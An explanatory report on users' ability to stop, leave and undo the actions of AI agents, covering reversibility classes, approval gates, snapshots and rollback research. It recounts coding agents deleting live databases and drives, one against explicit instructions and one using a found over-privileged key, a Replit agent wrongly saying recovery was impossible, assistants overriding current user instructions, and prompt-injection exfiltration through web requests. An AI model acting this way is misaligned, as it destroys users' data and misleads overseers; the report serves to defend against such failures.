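# Human override, exit and reversibility in long-running use of AI systems

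## What override, exit and reversibility mean

Override, exit and reversibility are three kinds of control a person can have over an AI system. Roughly, override is the power to stop or correct the system, exit is the power to give it up, and reversibility is the chance of undoing what it did. All three mattered less when chatbots only produced text. Many people now use assistants that send email, move money and store information about their users from one month to the next, so the effects of a mistake can last after the conversation ends.

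Hanna, an invented user, translates technical manuals and has used a single AI assistant for a year. It answers her routine email, sorts her files, pays her bills and advises her on a quarrel with her sister. The assistant is an agent, an AI system that acts in several steps towards a goal its user has set. It has now stored her clients' terminology, her payment dates and a good deal about her family.

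*Override* means that a person stops, corrects or overrules an AI system and their decision takes effect. If Hanna types "stop" and the assistant finishes the batch of payments anyway, she has only made a request, because her decision did not take effect.

*Reversibility* is the degree to which someone able and authorised to do so can restore the state before an AI's action. It depends on who is trying. Hanna can restore a deleted file herself if she has a checkpoint, a saved state to which she can return the system. A mistaken bank transfer is harder to reverse because only the bank or the recipient can send the money back. Once a client has read an email, nobody can undo that. The only remedy left is compensation, a second action, such as a refund or an apology, that makes up for one that nobody can exactly undo.

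*Exit* means stopping the use of an AI system, whether the user replaces it with another system, with human work or with nothing. *Practical exit* is exit whose consequences the user can bear, not just exit that the contract permits.

Hanna can have override, exit or reversibility without the other two. If she halts a run of ten payments after the fourth, the override has worked, but four payments have still gone out. If the assistant rearranges her files overnight and she has no way to interrupt it, she can still put everything back in the morning, provided her storage service keeps last week's versions. She may also be free to cancel her subscription tonight, but cancelling won't recall emails the assistant has sent or return money it has spent.

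Long use can also weaken a user's ability to override an assistant, even if the cancel button still works. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user outweigh the user's current instruction, though the user never authorised this. For example, Hanna has always turned down rush jobs, so when she asks the assistant to accept one, it drafts a polite refusal. Lock-in is the opposite of sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now.

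Exit can also fail after a user has taken steps to leave. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) quotes a user of an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over time. The user had cleared the history, switched off the "away" messages and archived the chat, but still got a notification from the companion most days. A single complaint cannot establish how common the problem is, but it does show that deleting a chat, archiving it and being rid of it are different things.

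### Who can stop, change or end what

Hanna's assistant has a user, a provider and a deployer. Hanna is the user. The provider is the company that makes or runs the system and can change or withdraw it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets its permissions. Hanna bought her own subscription, so she does the deployer's job herself. If she worked for a translation agency that supplied the assistant, the agency would be the deployer.

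| | Can stop | Can change | Can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A task in progress, if the interface allows it | Instructions, and whatever stored memories the provider lets her edit | Her own use |
| Deployer | The assistant's work for its staff | Permissions, connected accounts, the choice of plan | The contract, and with it every employee's use |
| Provider | The service, for one user or for everyone | The model, its memory, its rules and its price | The product |

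The law divides the work in much the same way. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to build the means of halting them, and deployers to ensure that people exercise oversight in practice. Neither duty settles who may order a halt or on what evidence. (A general assistant like Hanna's probably falls outside the high-risk category anyway.) Someone must therefore decide who may press the stop button, and an employee whose agency has never done so may well hesitate to press it.

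As Perez explains, a model by itself only outputs a request, such as one to send an email, and an ordinary program that holds the passwords and digital keys carries it out. Revoking a key or closing an account therefore stops the action whatever the model outputs. Hanna could easily overlook this, but it means she can cut the assistant off from her money at the bank without its cooperation, provided she knows where the permission is held.

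None of Hanna's controls affects the provider's own decisions. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and users lost access without choosing to leave. Worldwide access returned only on July 1. A provider can also keep the service running but change the underlying AI. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) examines this power over AI companions, which a provider can remake while the interaction formally continues. The paper objects to the provider having this power and makes no claim about what the AI is. The provider could likewise replace the adviser Hanna talks to in the evenings while keeping its name and her chat history.

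### Leaving, complaining and the cost of switching

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people do when a supplier or an organisation lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining, which he called voice. Exit and voice affect each other. A supplier listens more closely to a customer who could go elsewhere, but when the unhappiest customers leave, fewer remain to complain.

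ChatGPT users exercised voice in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. They protested within hours, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 public posts from the protest. About 13% expressed dependence on the model for work, about 27% expressed attachment to it as a companion, and only 6% expressed both. Work dependence and attachment make leaving hard in different ways, and a tool that moves files would help only with work dependence. The posts came from 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a vocal group rather than ChatGPT users in general.

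The protesters won by persuading the provider, which remained free to refuse. Some also depended on a deployer for access to the model, and one wrote of being stuck on a team account that didn't have it. Earlier research that Lai reviews found that users of online platforms protest more when a company decides alone and leaving is hard, so this kind of protest arises partly because users can't easily leave.

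Economists call the expense of leaving a switching cost. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, writes that this cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to make it again for another, as when changing banks or learning a new software package. When the cost is large, the buyer is locked in, and sellers can charge little at first and a lot later, as with cheap printers and expensive ink. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge. Klemperer doubts that this usually happens, though he grants that convincing empirical evidence is scarce. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, note that lock-in also hinders customers from changing supplier when a rival becomes more efficient, which matters in AI because models improve every few months.

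Hanna has invested a year of corrections, preferences and uploaded files. It is uncertain how much investments like hers keep people from switching assistants. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants as their main one for different tasks. Lock-in could explain that gap, but so could most people trying two assistants and settling on the one they like. Zou, who works at the company Profound, leaves open how much is habit and how much is fit.

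*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that the longer people use an AI system, the more they lose by switching to another. They lose the memory tailored to them and have to teach the new system from scratch. If that memory includes intimate disclosures, the loss is psychological as well as functional. The paper suggests, but does not test, that strong rights to data portability, which let people take their data from one service and use it in another, would weaken this effect.

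*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents should reduce the effort of switching systems towards zero. Most of what keeps people from switching is the work of moving old data, updating recurring payments and telling everyone concerned. Agents can do all of that, and can run the new system beside the old one until it is stable. Coordination stays hard, because users can't force the people they deal with to move too.

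This seems right for Hanna's invoices and files, as long as the old provider allows them to be exported. But no agent can give her back the year of bookkeeping practice she missed, or turn a new assistant into the one she confided in.

### The person who has to take over

People who override an AI system, or stop using it and return to human work, have to do something in its place. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is hard, using examples from process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the human operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

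Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than average. Knowledge fades too, since people recall well only what they use often.

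The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the system. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm has had no such time. Constant monitoring can't solve this, because even a motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

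Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. She also observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

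Hanna is no plant operator, and her work needs no fine timing, but the argument about knowledge and the current picture fits her well. A year ago she knew which clients paid late. If the assistant fails on the day her tax payment is due, she must find out what it has already paid before she can decide anything. Her unaided performance, meaning how well she does a task when the AI is not available, has probably dropped without her noticing, since nothing has called on it. (Researchers have since measured such losses with AI.)

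*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) objects that oversight requirements such as those in the AI Act specify that a human be present but don't address the conditions for that person's competence. It proposes that deployers track operators' capacity over time instead of certifying it once.

### A test of practical exit

Whether exit is practical depends on a comparison between the cost of leaving and the cost of staying. Hanna's cost of leaving has several parts:

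- data that she cannot take with her, such as the assistant's notes on her clients' terminology
- skill that she has lost and would have to relearn
- work that she would interrupt, with slow replies to clients for a while
- attachment to the adviser she has talked to in the evenings
- contract terms, for instance an annual plan with seven months to run.

The disadvantages of staying with the present assistant are whatever it does worse than the alternative, any higher price, and the risk that the provider changes or withdraws it.

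Where both sides come down to time, the sum is simple:

payback in weeks = hours needed to leave ÷ hours lost each week by staying

In an invented example, Hanna loses one hour a week by staying with her old assistant and would need 40 hours to rebuild her context with a new one. If she switched, she would make up that time after 40 weeks. An import tool that cut the 40 hours to 10 would shorten this to 10 weeks, even with no change in the quality of either assistant.

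Whether leaving is bearable depends on more than the payback period. Hanna has to find 40 hours, a full working week, before she gains anything. Delay can also add to the work of leaving. If the 40 hours built up evenly over her year with the assistant, another six months would raise them to 60 and lengthen the payback period to 60 weeks. The weekly loss is harder to estimate, but she could do it by giving a second assistant the same tasks for a fortnight. Attachment can't be measured in hours, so it is better to note it beside the calculation than to force it in.

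The effort of leaving matters even to a satisfied user. If each customer would need 40 hours to leave, a provider can let the service get much worse before many of them do, and it has less reason to act on their complaints in the meantime.

All of this assumes that the controls work for the person who needs them. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, counts a proposed control only once the participant can use it. He applied this test to Alicia, a personal agent that he built and has used since January 2026. One control clearly passed, which was that Alicia must get his confirmation before it sends an email. This is an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one proposed action before the agent carries it out. He could do much of the rest, such as changing the agent's permissions or correcting its sources, only because he was also the builder or owned the files. General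 controls for revoking permissions and recovering from errors were still proposals. Because he was both builder and user, the agent had looked more open to challenge than an ordinary user would find it.

This is a single case, and he drew up the audit's categories himself. The criterion is still useful because anyone can apply it. Hanna can count her stop button once she has pressed it during a harmless task and seen the task end. She can count her export button once she has opened the exported file in another assistant.

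Securing these controls starts before the assistant acts, with sorting its actions according to whether anyone can undo them and deciding which ones a person must approve. The next steps are building a stop that works and keeping people able to do the work without the AI. The report then covers exit, including moving history and memory to another assistant, leaving an AI companion, ending or changing an AI that people are attached to, planning an organisation's exit from its supplier and, last, dependence that no single user can leave.

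## Sorting an AI's actions by whether they can be undone, and preparing the undo

An agent that asks permission for every action saves its user little work, but without any checks it could do damage that nobody can repair. One way to decide when it should ask is to sort actions beforehand by whether they can be undone. The agent then takes reversible actions without asking, and a person decides the rest. This works only if the undo exists, so whoever sets the permissions also has to prepare it. Hanna does the deployer's job herself, so she has to do both.

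### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts an agent's tool calls into five Reversibility Classes. A tool is a function the agent can use, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. The examples below come from Hanna's work.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Reading last month's invoices | Act alone |
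| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Renaming files in a folder that keeps old versions | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and knowable cost | Booking a train ticket with a €15 cancellation fee | Ask, or spend from a budget approved beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Paying the wrong supplier by bank transfer | Ask every time |
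| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending one client's confidential manual to another | Never act alone |

An agent can make R1 changes without asking, so the conditions for R1 are strict. Exact restoration needs a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. Whoever restores that state must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of everything the assistant did to Hanna's files might supply the record, but it would not give her the authority to restore them or assure her that nobody had read them in the meantime.

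A call with several effects takes the class of its worst one, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The details of the call matter too, because the same database tool may read a table or wipe it. Waghmare and Sufi warn against trusting a command just because it begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, since a function inside it can still make changes.

The classes leave out severity. A refundable €5,000 purchase is R2, but it could empty Hanna's account in the week her rent is due, so she would still want a spending limit.

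Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call an action idempotent if it leaves the world as it was, reversible if it has an exact inverse, compensable if a further action can make the result acceptable, and irreversible otherwise. The first three classes match R0, R1 and R2 fairly well, and the last covers both R3 and R4. The word "idempotent" is a little confusing here, because in computing it usually means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

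The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A correction would be enough if Hanna's assistant gave a client the wrong delivery date, but not if it attached someone else's manual. The stricter rule seems the better default, because the tool has the same name in both cases and so the name can't show whether a correction would be enough.

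From their classes Zhai and colleagues derive a *reversibility ratio* for a task:

ρ = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all tools available for the task

If Hanna's assistant had 20 tools, of which 12 only read data and 3 had exact inverses, the ratio would be (12 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.75. The paper's main claim is that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how well it can adapt when its user changes their mind. A better model can't unsend an email, so the only remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function, or to postpone the irreversible steps. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical advice is sound. A deployer can often do more by choosing different tools than by choosing a more capable agent.

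### How often the agent would have to ask

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. They gave 333 tools a draft label of R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Their default gate, the program that checks each call before it runs, asks a person about everything from R2 upwards:

(18 + 39 + 115) ÷ 536 = 172 ÷ 536 ≈ 0.321

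An agent that called tools in exactly these proportions would therefore ask on about 321 of every 1,000 calls. In the terms of *Revisable by Design*, the registry has a ratio of about 0.68, which is the share of calls this agent would make without asking.

However, a category's share of the tools in a registry does not show how often an agent uses those tools. An assistant may read fifty files before it sends one email. Zhai and colleagues overlook this when they infer that a run of *n* actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* with an unavoidable cost. That would hold if an agent used all its tools about equally often. In their test scenarios, eight harmless or reversible steps come before the first compensable one.

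Recorded behaviour gives a better estimate. Waghmare and Sufi replayed the logs of an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in simulated customer service, and counted how often their gate would have paused it for approval. In 1,209 harmless runs containing 8,761 calls, they found 1,904 pauses, or about 217 per 1,000 calls and 1.6 per run. The rate varied widely with the work. Harmless tasks in a workplace chat program would have triggered 47 pauses in 116 calls, and travel planning only 6 in 127. A deployer can get a usable figure by running the same count on its own logs.

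The finer classes did not reduce interruptions. A cruder rule, which asks before any action that writes, would have produced 1,895 prompts, nine fewer than the finer classes. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have passed the gate without a prompt. Nobody was there to answer the prompts, so the replay does not show how people would respond to them.

The gate did better than the cruder rule against attacks in which hidden instructions steer an agent towards someone else's goal. It would have paused all 29 of the successful attacks that the researchers could tie to a particular action, while the cruder rule would have paused 18. The whole difference came from the assumption that fetching a web page can leak private data, because the page's address can contain that data. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate's count fell to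 18.

The labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with AI help and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75 of them (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six. He approved most of the ratings in batches after seeing an AI's proposal, so the match rate measures neither accuracy nor independent agreement. The disagreement was greatest, and matters most, for tools labelled R1. The sample included all 31 of them, and Sufi kept just one at R1, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Moving those 30 tools alone would raise the estimate from 321 to 377 requests per 1,000 calls.

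The trouble is partly that people disagree about who counts as an outsider. If the assistant moves an appointment in Hanna's calendar, the calendar may notify her client. Waghmare and Sufi's current rule excludes such incidental notices and classes the call by whether she can move the appointment back. A reviewer who counts every notice will put the call in a higher class.

A deployer also can't simply rely on the labels that come with the tools. MCP lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Among 481 tools with comparable hints, the hints and the registry gave different results on whether to ask a person in 61 cases. In 20 of these, following the hints would have let the call through without asking a person. The protocol's own specification includes a warning against trusting hints from an untrusted source, and there is no hint to show that an action can be compensated,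 or by whom.

A universal list of reversible tools therefore looks unlikely. But Hanna can make her own, because she knows which of her folders keep old versions and which of her bookings are refundable.

### Snapshots, and the work that comes after them

The simplest undo is a snapshot, a copy of a file or database at one moment. The system must copy the file and confirm that the copy exists before the agent edits it. If the edit is wrong, the system writes the copy back. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployer to lower an edit to a private file to R1 on this basis. If the copy fails, the edit returns to its original class and the agent must ask before making it.

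Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's work. Suppose a snapshot of Hanna's glossary is taken at 9:00, the assistant rewrites an entry at 9:05, and a colleague adds 30 terms at 11:00. At noon Hanna notices the bad entry and restores the snapshot. This removes the colleague's 30 terms along with the bad entry, because the snapshot holds the whole file as it stood at 9:00 and has no record of which changes were the assistant's.

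Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files and three ways of restoring them:

| Later edit by someone else | Write back the whole snapshot | Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit, keeps the later work |
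| On the same line | Erases the later work | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. If the agent and the colleague have changed the same line, a person has to decide which words to keep.

The same thing happened in a database, where the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo this also erased the row. The undo passed the usual check because the database was back to its state before the agent acted. A restoration test therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

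Databases also have a ROLLBACK command, but it cancels only changes that are still pending. In the tests, the agent's updates had already taken effect, so there was nothing to cancel. The method that worked was to save the old value beforehand and restore it only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. If someone had changed it since, the reverse update left the newer value in place.

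Git, which keeps successive versions of code, can fail to undo an agent's action correctly. In a few tiny, hand-picked tests, its usual command for undoing the latest commit (a saved set of changes) worked on an ordinary commit. But when a colleague had committed after the agent, the command took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. During an unfinished merge, it restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. The tests show that such failures occur, but not how often.

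Snapshots also expire. The hosting company Railway's *Backups* page describes daily copies of a database's disk, which last six days, and weekly copies, which last 27. A customer who notices a mistake after ten days has to restore a weekly copy, which may lack several days of good work from before the mistake.

### Compensating in reverse order

Copying files is not enough to undo actions that reach the outside world. The standard method for these comes from database research. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed breaking a long transaction into a sequence of short steps, which they called a saga, and preparing a compensating step for each. If steps 1, 2 and 3 have finished and step 4 fails, the system runs the compensations for 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

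The order in which steps are undone matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Say that Hanna's assistant opens a savings account, moves €2,000 into it and sets up a monthly payment from it. To reverse this, the assistant should cancel the monthly payment, then move the money back, then close the account. If it tried to close the account first, the bank might refuse because the account still held money, or might close it and leave the monthly payment to fail.

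A compensation has to be ready before the step it covers, and it can still fail, for example because the hotel refuses the refund or the free cancellation period has run out. A saga therefore needs a rule for failed compensations, which for someone like Hanna probably means that the assistant stops and gives her a list of what is still outstanding. It also makes sense to put the irreversible step last. If the assistant checks the dates, reserves the room and only then writes to the client, a problem with the room means that Hanna has to cancel the reservation but doesn't have to apologise to the client.

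Zhai and colleagues apply this to a user who changes an instruction halfway through. The burden of adapting has two parts, the compensations and the finished work that the agent throws away. Under their rule, the agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to just before it and keeps everything earlier. In one run, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. It kept the eight earlier steps, sent a correction for the proposal and replanned the rest.

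Across 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an AI judge scored the results from 1 to 5. Agents that followed the rule averaged 3.07 and threw away 0.78 finished actions per run. Agents that undid everything and started over averaged 3.17, which was not statistically better, and threw away 11.41. Agents that noted the new instruction but undid nothing averaged 2.78. The advantage of going back over undoing nothing was not consistent across reversibility ratios. Going back scored higher at a ratio of 0.75, the same at 1.0 and 0.25, and slightly lower at 0.5. Because the tools were simulated, the runs also did not include people acting on work before it was undone, such as a guest buying an outfit for an indoor event after reading the first proposal.

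Another approach is to check whether an action can be undone before taking it, and block it if it can't. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had people write down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it and how much is lost. Before a call goes through, the program works backwards to assemble a recovery sequence and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The sequence gets the lowest score of any step, so a single irreversible action brings it to zero. The program refuses the call if the sequence scores below 0.80.

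On simulated airline bookings, four of six agents did better with the check, gaining 0.11 to 0.18 in average task score (also between 0 and 1). Across all three kinds of work, only eight of 18 combinations of agent and task improved. Stronger agents often scored lower with the check. The best one fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 in retail. Some of that drop may be due to caution, because a blocked call can't complete a task, and the score does not measure harm avoided. Still, when the customer wants the irreversible action done, refusing outright looks like a poor substitute for asking.

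### Restoring the agent together with its surroundings

An agent in the middle of a task has its own state, called its context, which consists of its instructions, the results it has received and the conclusions it has drawn. If someone restores the files but not the context, the agent keeps working from an outdated description of them. Restoring only the context leaves the damage on disk and erases the agent's record of causing it.

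*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both the agent's context and its working folder. The system saves them each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what went wrong. The system then restores the context and folder to that checkpoint and adds the note. It reads the results of steps before the checkpoint from the log, so the agent doesn't repeat those steps.

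The team tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. An agent running on GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of tasks from other researchers, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The team also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one twice from the same point. 8% succeeded when the agent carried on, and 30% succeeded when it rewound.

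In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then build a catalogue without changing six deliberately damaged test files. The catalogue program had a wrong setting and overwrote all six. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, which recovered the files and kept the repairs, and then finished the task.

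Removing any one part eliminated most or all of the benefit. Success fell to 43.9% without the restored folder and 51.2% without the note, both below the 62.2% of the agent that could only continue. Without restoring the context, it was 65.9%, only slightly above that agent's rate. The headline result still calls for caution, because the test environment told the agent after every attempt which requirement it had missed, and Hanna's assistant gets no such message when it pays the wrong invoice.

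In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can request a rollback, and a separate reviewer, which uses the same model, also checks the work at intervals. If the reviewer agrees to a rollback, another step selects the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. The system keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but drops claims about the current situation that the restoration has made false, such as "the door is open".

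They tested it with three models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, science experiments and general research questions. The average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best competing method, depending on the model. On the science tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3, the full system succeeded in 76.75% of cases. It succeeded in 70.48% when it kept the lessons but did not go back, and in 69.37% when it went back but did not keep the lessons. The full system went back less than once per task. An older method that went back about three times per task succeeded in 53.51% of cases, below the 67.89% for an agent with no recovery at all, so more rollback did not mean better results.

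In both experiments, the software chose when to return to an earlier checkpoint, and the teams measured whether it finished its task. A person could use the same checkpoints to overrule the software, but neither experiment tested that.

Restoring a checkpoint would not fix many failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The errors also came early, typically 18% of the way through a run, and surfaced much later. If someone keeps only the last few checkpoints, all of them may already contain the mistake.

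Restoring a checkpoint can also cause new damage. AgentRewind restores only the agent's context and the working folder, so a payment made after the checkpoint still stands. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, describes how a restored agent can then pay again. Ordinary software guards against duplicates by giving each request a fixed reference, but a restored agent writes its request afresh. If the first request read "Invoice 118" and the second reads "Inv. 118, May", the bank treats them as two payments. The remedy is to keep a list of outside actions separate from the checkpoint, so the restore can't erase it, and to make the agent check the list before acting.

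### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

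The record existed and Lemkin had the authority to restore it, so strictly speaking all three requirements were met. But he lacked reliable knowledge that he could restore it, because he had asked the agent instead of testing the rollback beforehand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent can plan without making changes.

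The second case came late the same year. A photographer in Greece, who gave his name as Tassos M., was using Google's coding tool Antigravity to build a small program for sorting pictures. By his account, he had it in a mode that runs commands without asking. The agent tried to clear the project's temporary files with a Windows delete command, but the command pointed at the top of his D: drive and included an option that suppresses the confirmation prompt. Files deleted this way skip the Recycle Bin, and recovery software failed to bring back his images and videos. He owned the computer and no outsider was involved, but he couldn't undo the deletion because there was no record of the drive's contents to restore from.

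In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the deletion, while he still thought the data was lost.

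The agent needed a digital key for that and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, and Crane had not known that it also allowed every other operation, including deletion. The agent sent a single command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the live database was deleted in nine seconds. The recent backups were lost too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could reach was three months old.

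The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, which Crane treats as a confession. The answer is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since a model will produce a plausible account of almost anything on request, but it confirms that written rules had not prevented the command. Crane concludes that the limits should be built into the key and the deletion function, where they hold whatever the model outputs.

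Railway later recovered the database. The data had survived, but only Railway had the authority to restore it. By then PocketOS had gone back to the three-month-old copy and its customers had been re-entering bookings by hand, so someone presumably had to reconcile the recovered data with the weekend's work.

On April 13, eleven days earlier, another customer had already deleted a volume through the same programming interface and asked for help on Railway's forum, in a thread called *Postgress volume lost*. A staff member replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway offered a 48-hour recovery window only for deletions made by hand on its website, so the window didn't cover deletions by agents, which use the programming interface. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway after the PocketOS recovery, confirmed this gap, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced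 that the company had closed it. A deletion through either route now hides the data for 48 hours before erasing it.

That improvement moved this one action from R4 to something close to R1 without any change to the agent. But 48 hours may be too short over a weekend. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, and a business that closes at weekends would not return until Monday, after the 48 hours had run out on Sunday.

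### Disclosure, and why rollback is rare

None of these repairs would have helped if the agent had published the database instead of deleting it. Another copy can replace deleted data, but a disclosure puts copies in mailboxes and memories that the sender has no access to. Waghmare and Sufi therefore let a deployer lower the class of other actions by arranging a backup, but never the class of a disclosure.

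It also means the order of actions matters. Reading a confidential file and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that does the first and then the second could send the file's contents out in the page's address. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore tracks the session. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send something outside rises to R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. Hanna could get much of the same protection by using separate assistant sessions for client manuals and browsing.

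Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with lasting memory. They found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 200 with writing it, and only 27, about 6%, with any kind of rollback, which they call the rarest capability. The survey maps selected research and does not count products.

Their explanation is that rollback depends on preparation made when the system acts. Suppose Hanna's assistant stored a wrong account number for a supplier in March. She can easily correct the number in June, but to undo its effects, she would have to find every payment that used it. She can do that only if the assistant recorded, at the time of each payment, which stored fact it relied on. Most systems don't record this. Researchers' tests don't require it either, since they check whether an action completed the task, not whether anyone could later trace and reverse it.

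Some of the 27 works restore a stored fact, some compensate for a half-finished sequence of steps, and some deal with effects already out in the world, such as a payment. Users most need the last kind, which Ding and colleagues think is rarer still.

### Testing an undo before relying on it

An undo can fail for reasons its name doesn't suggest. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and then reopened it. This restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. If an assistant closes Hanna's tabs, whether she can recover her half-written letter depends on the browser and on how the website was built.

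A restore may have failed even if the system reports success. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (July 2026), a Railway customer described reattaching a deleted volume within the recovery window. The system listed the volume as "Ready", with 1,689 megabytes in use, but every attempt to browse the files produced an error.

Hanna can test an undo in an afternoon, using a copy of a folder and a refundable purchase of a few euros:

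1. Write down what the undo is supposed to restore, who can carry it out and how long it stays available.
2. Let the assistant make a deliberate mistake in the copy, undo it, then open the files and use them. A status message is not enough.
3. Repeat the test, but add a paragraph by hand between the mistake and the undo. If the paragraph disappears, the undo is safe only for files that nobody else edits.
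4. Carry out the undo with the account and the permissions that would be available on a bad day, without help from the assistant or the provider. If it takes an email to customer support, the action belongs in R3.
5. Switch the backup off and ask for the same change. The assistant should now ask first or decline.
6. Make the small purchase, restore the assistant to a checkpoint from before it and give the same instruction again. If a second order goes out, the assistant needs a list of completed payments that survives the restore.
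7. Cancel the purchase, and note how much money comes back and how many days it takes.

An organisation should add a trial in which someone discovers the mistake late, such as on the Monday after a Friday deletion. It should also repeat the tests whenever a tool or a provider's terms change, since an action that was R1 may have become R4 even if the organisation hasn't changed its settings.

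## Deciding when a person must approve

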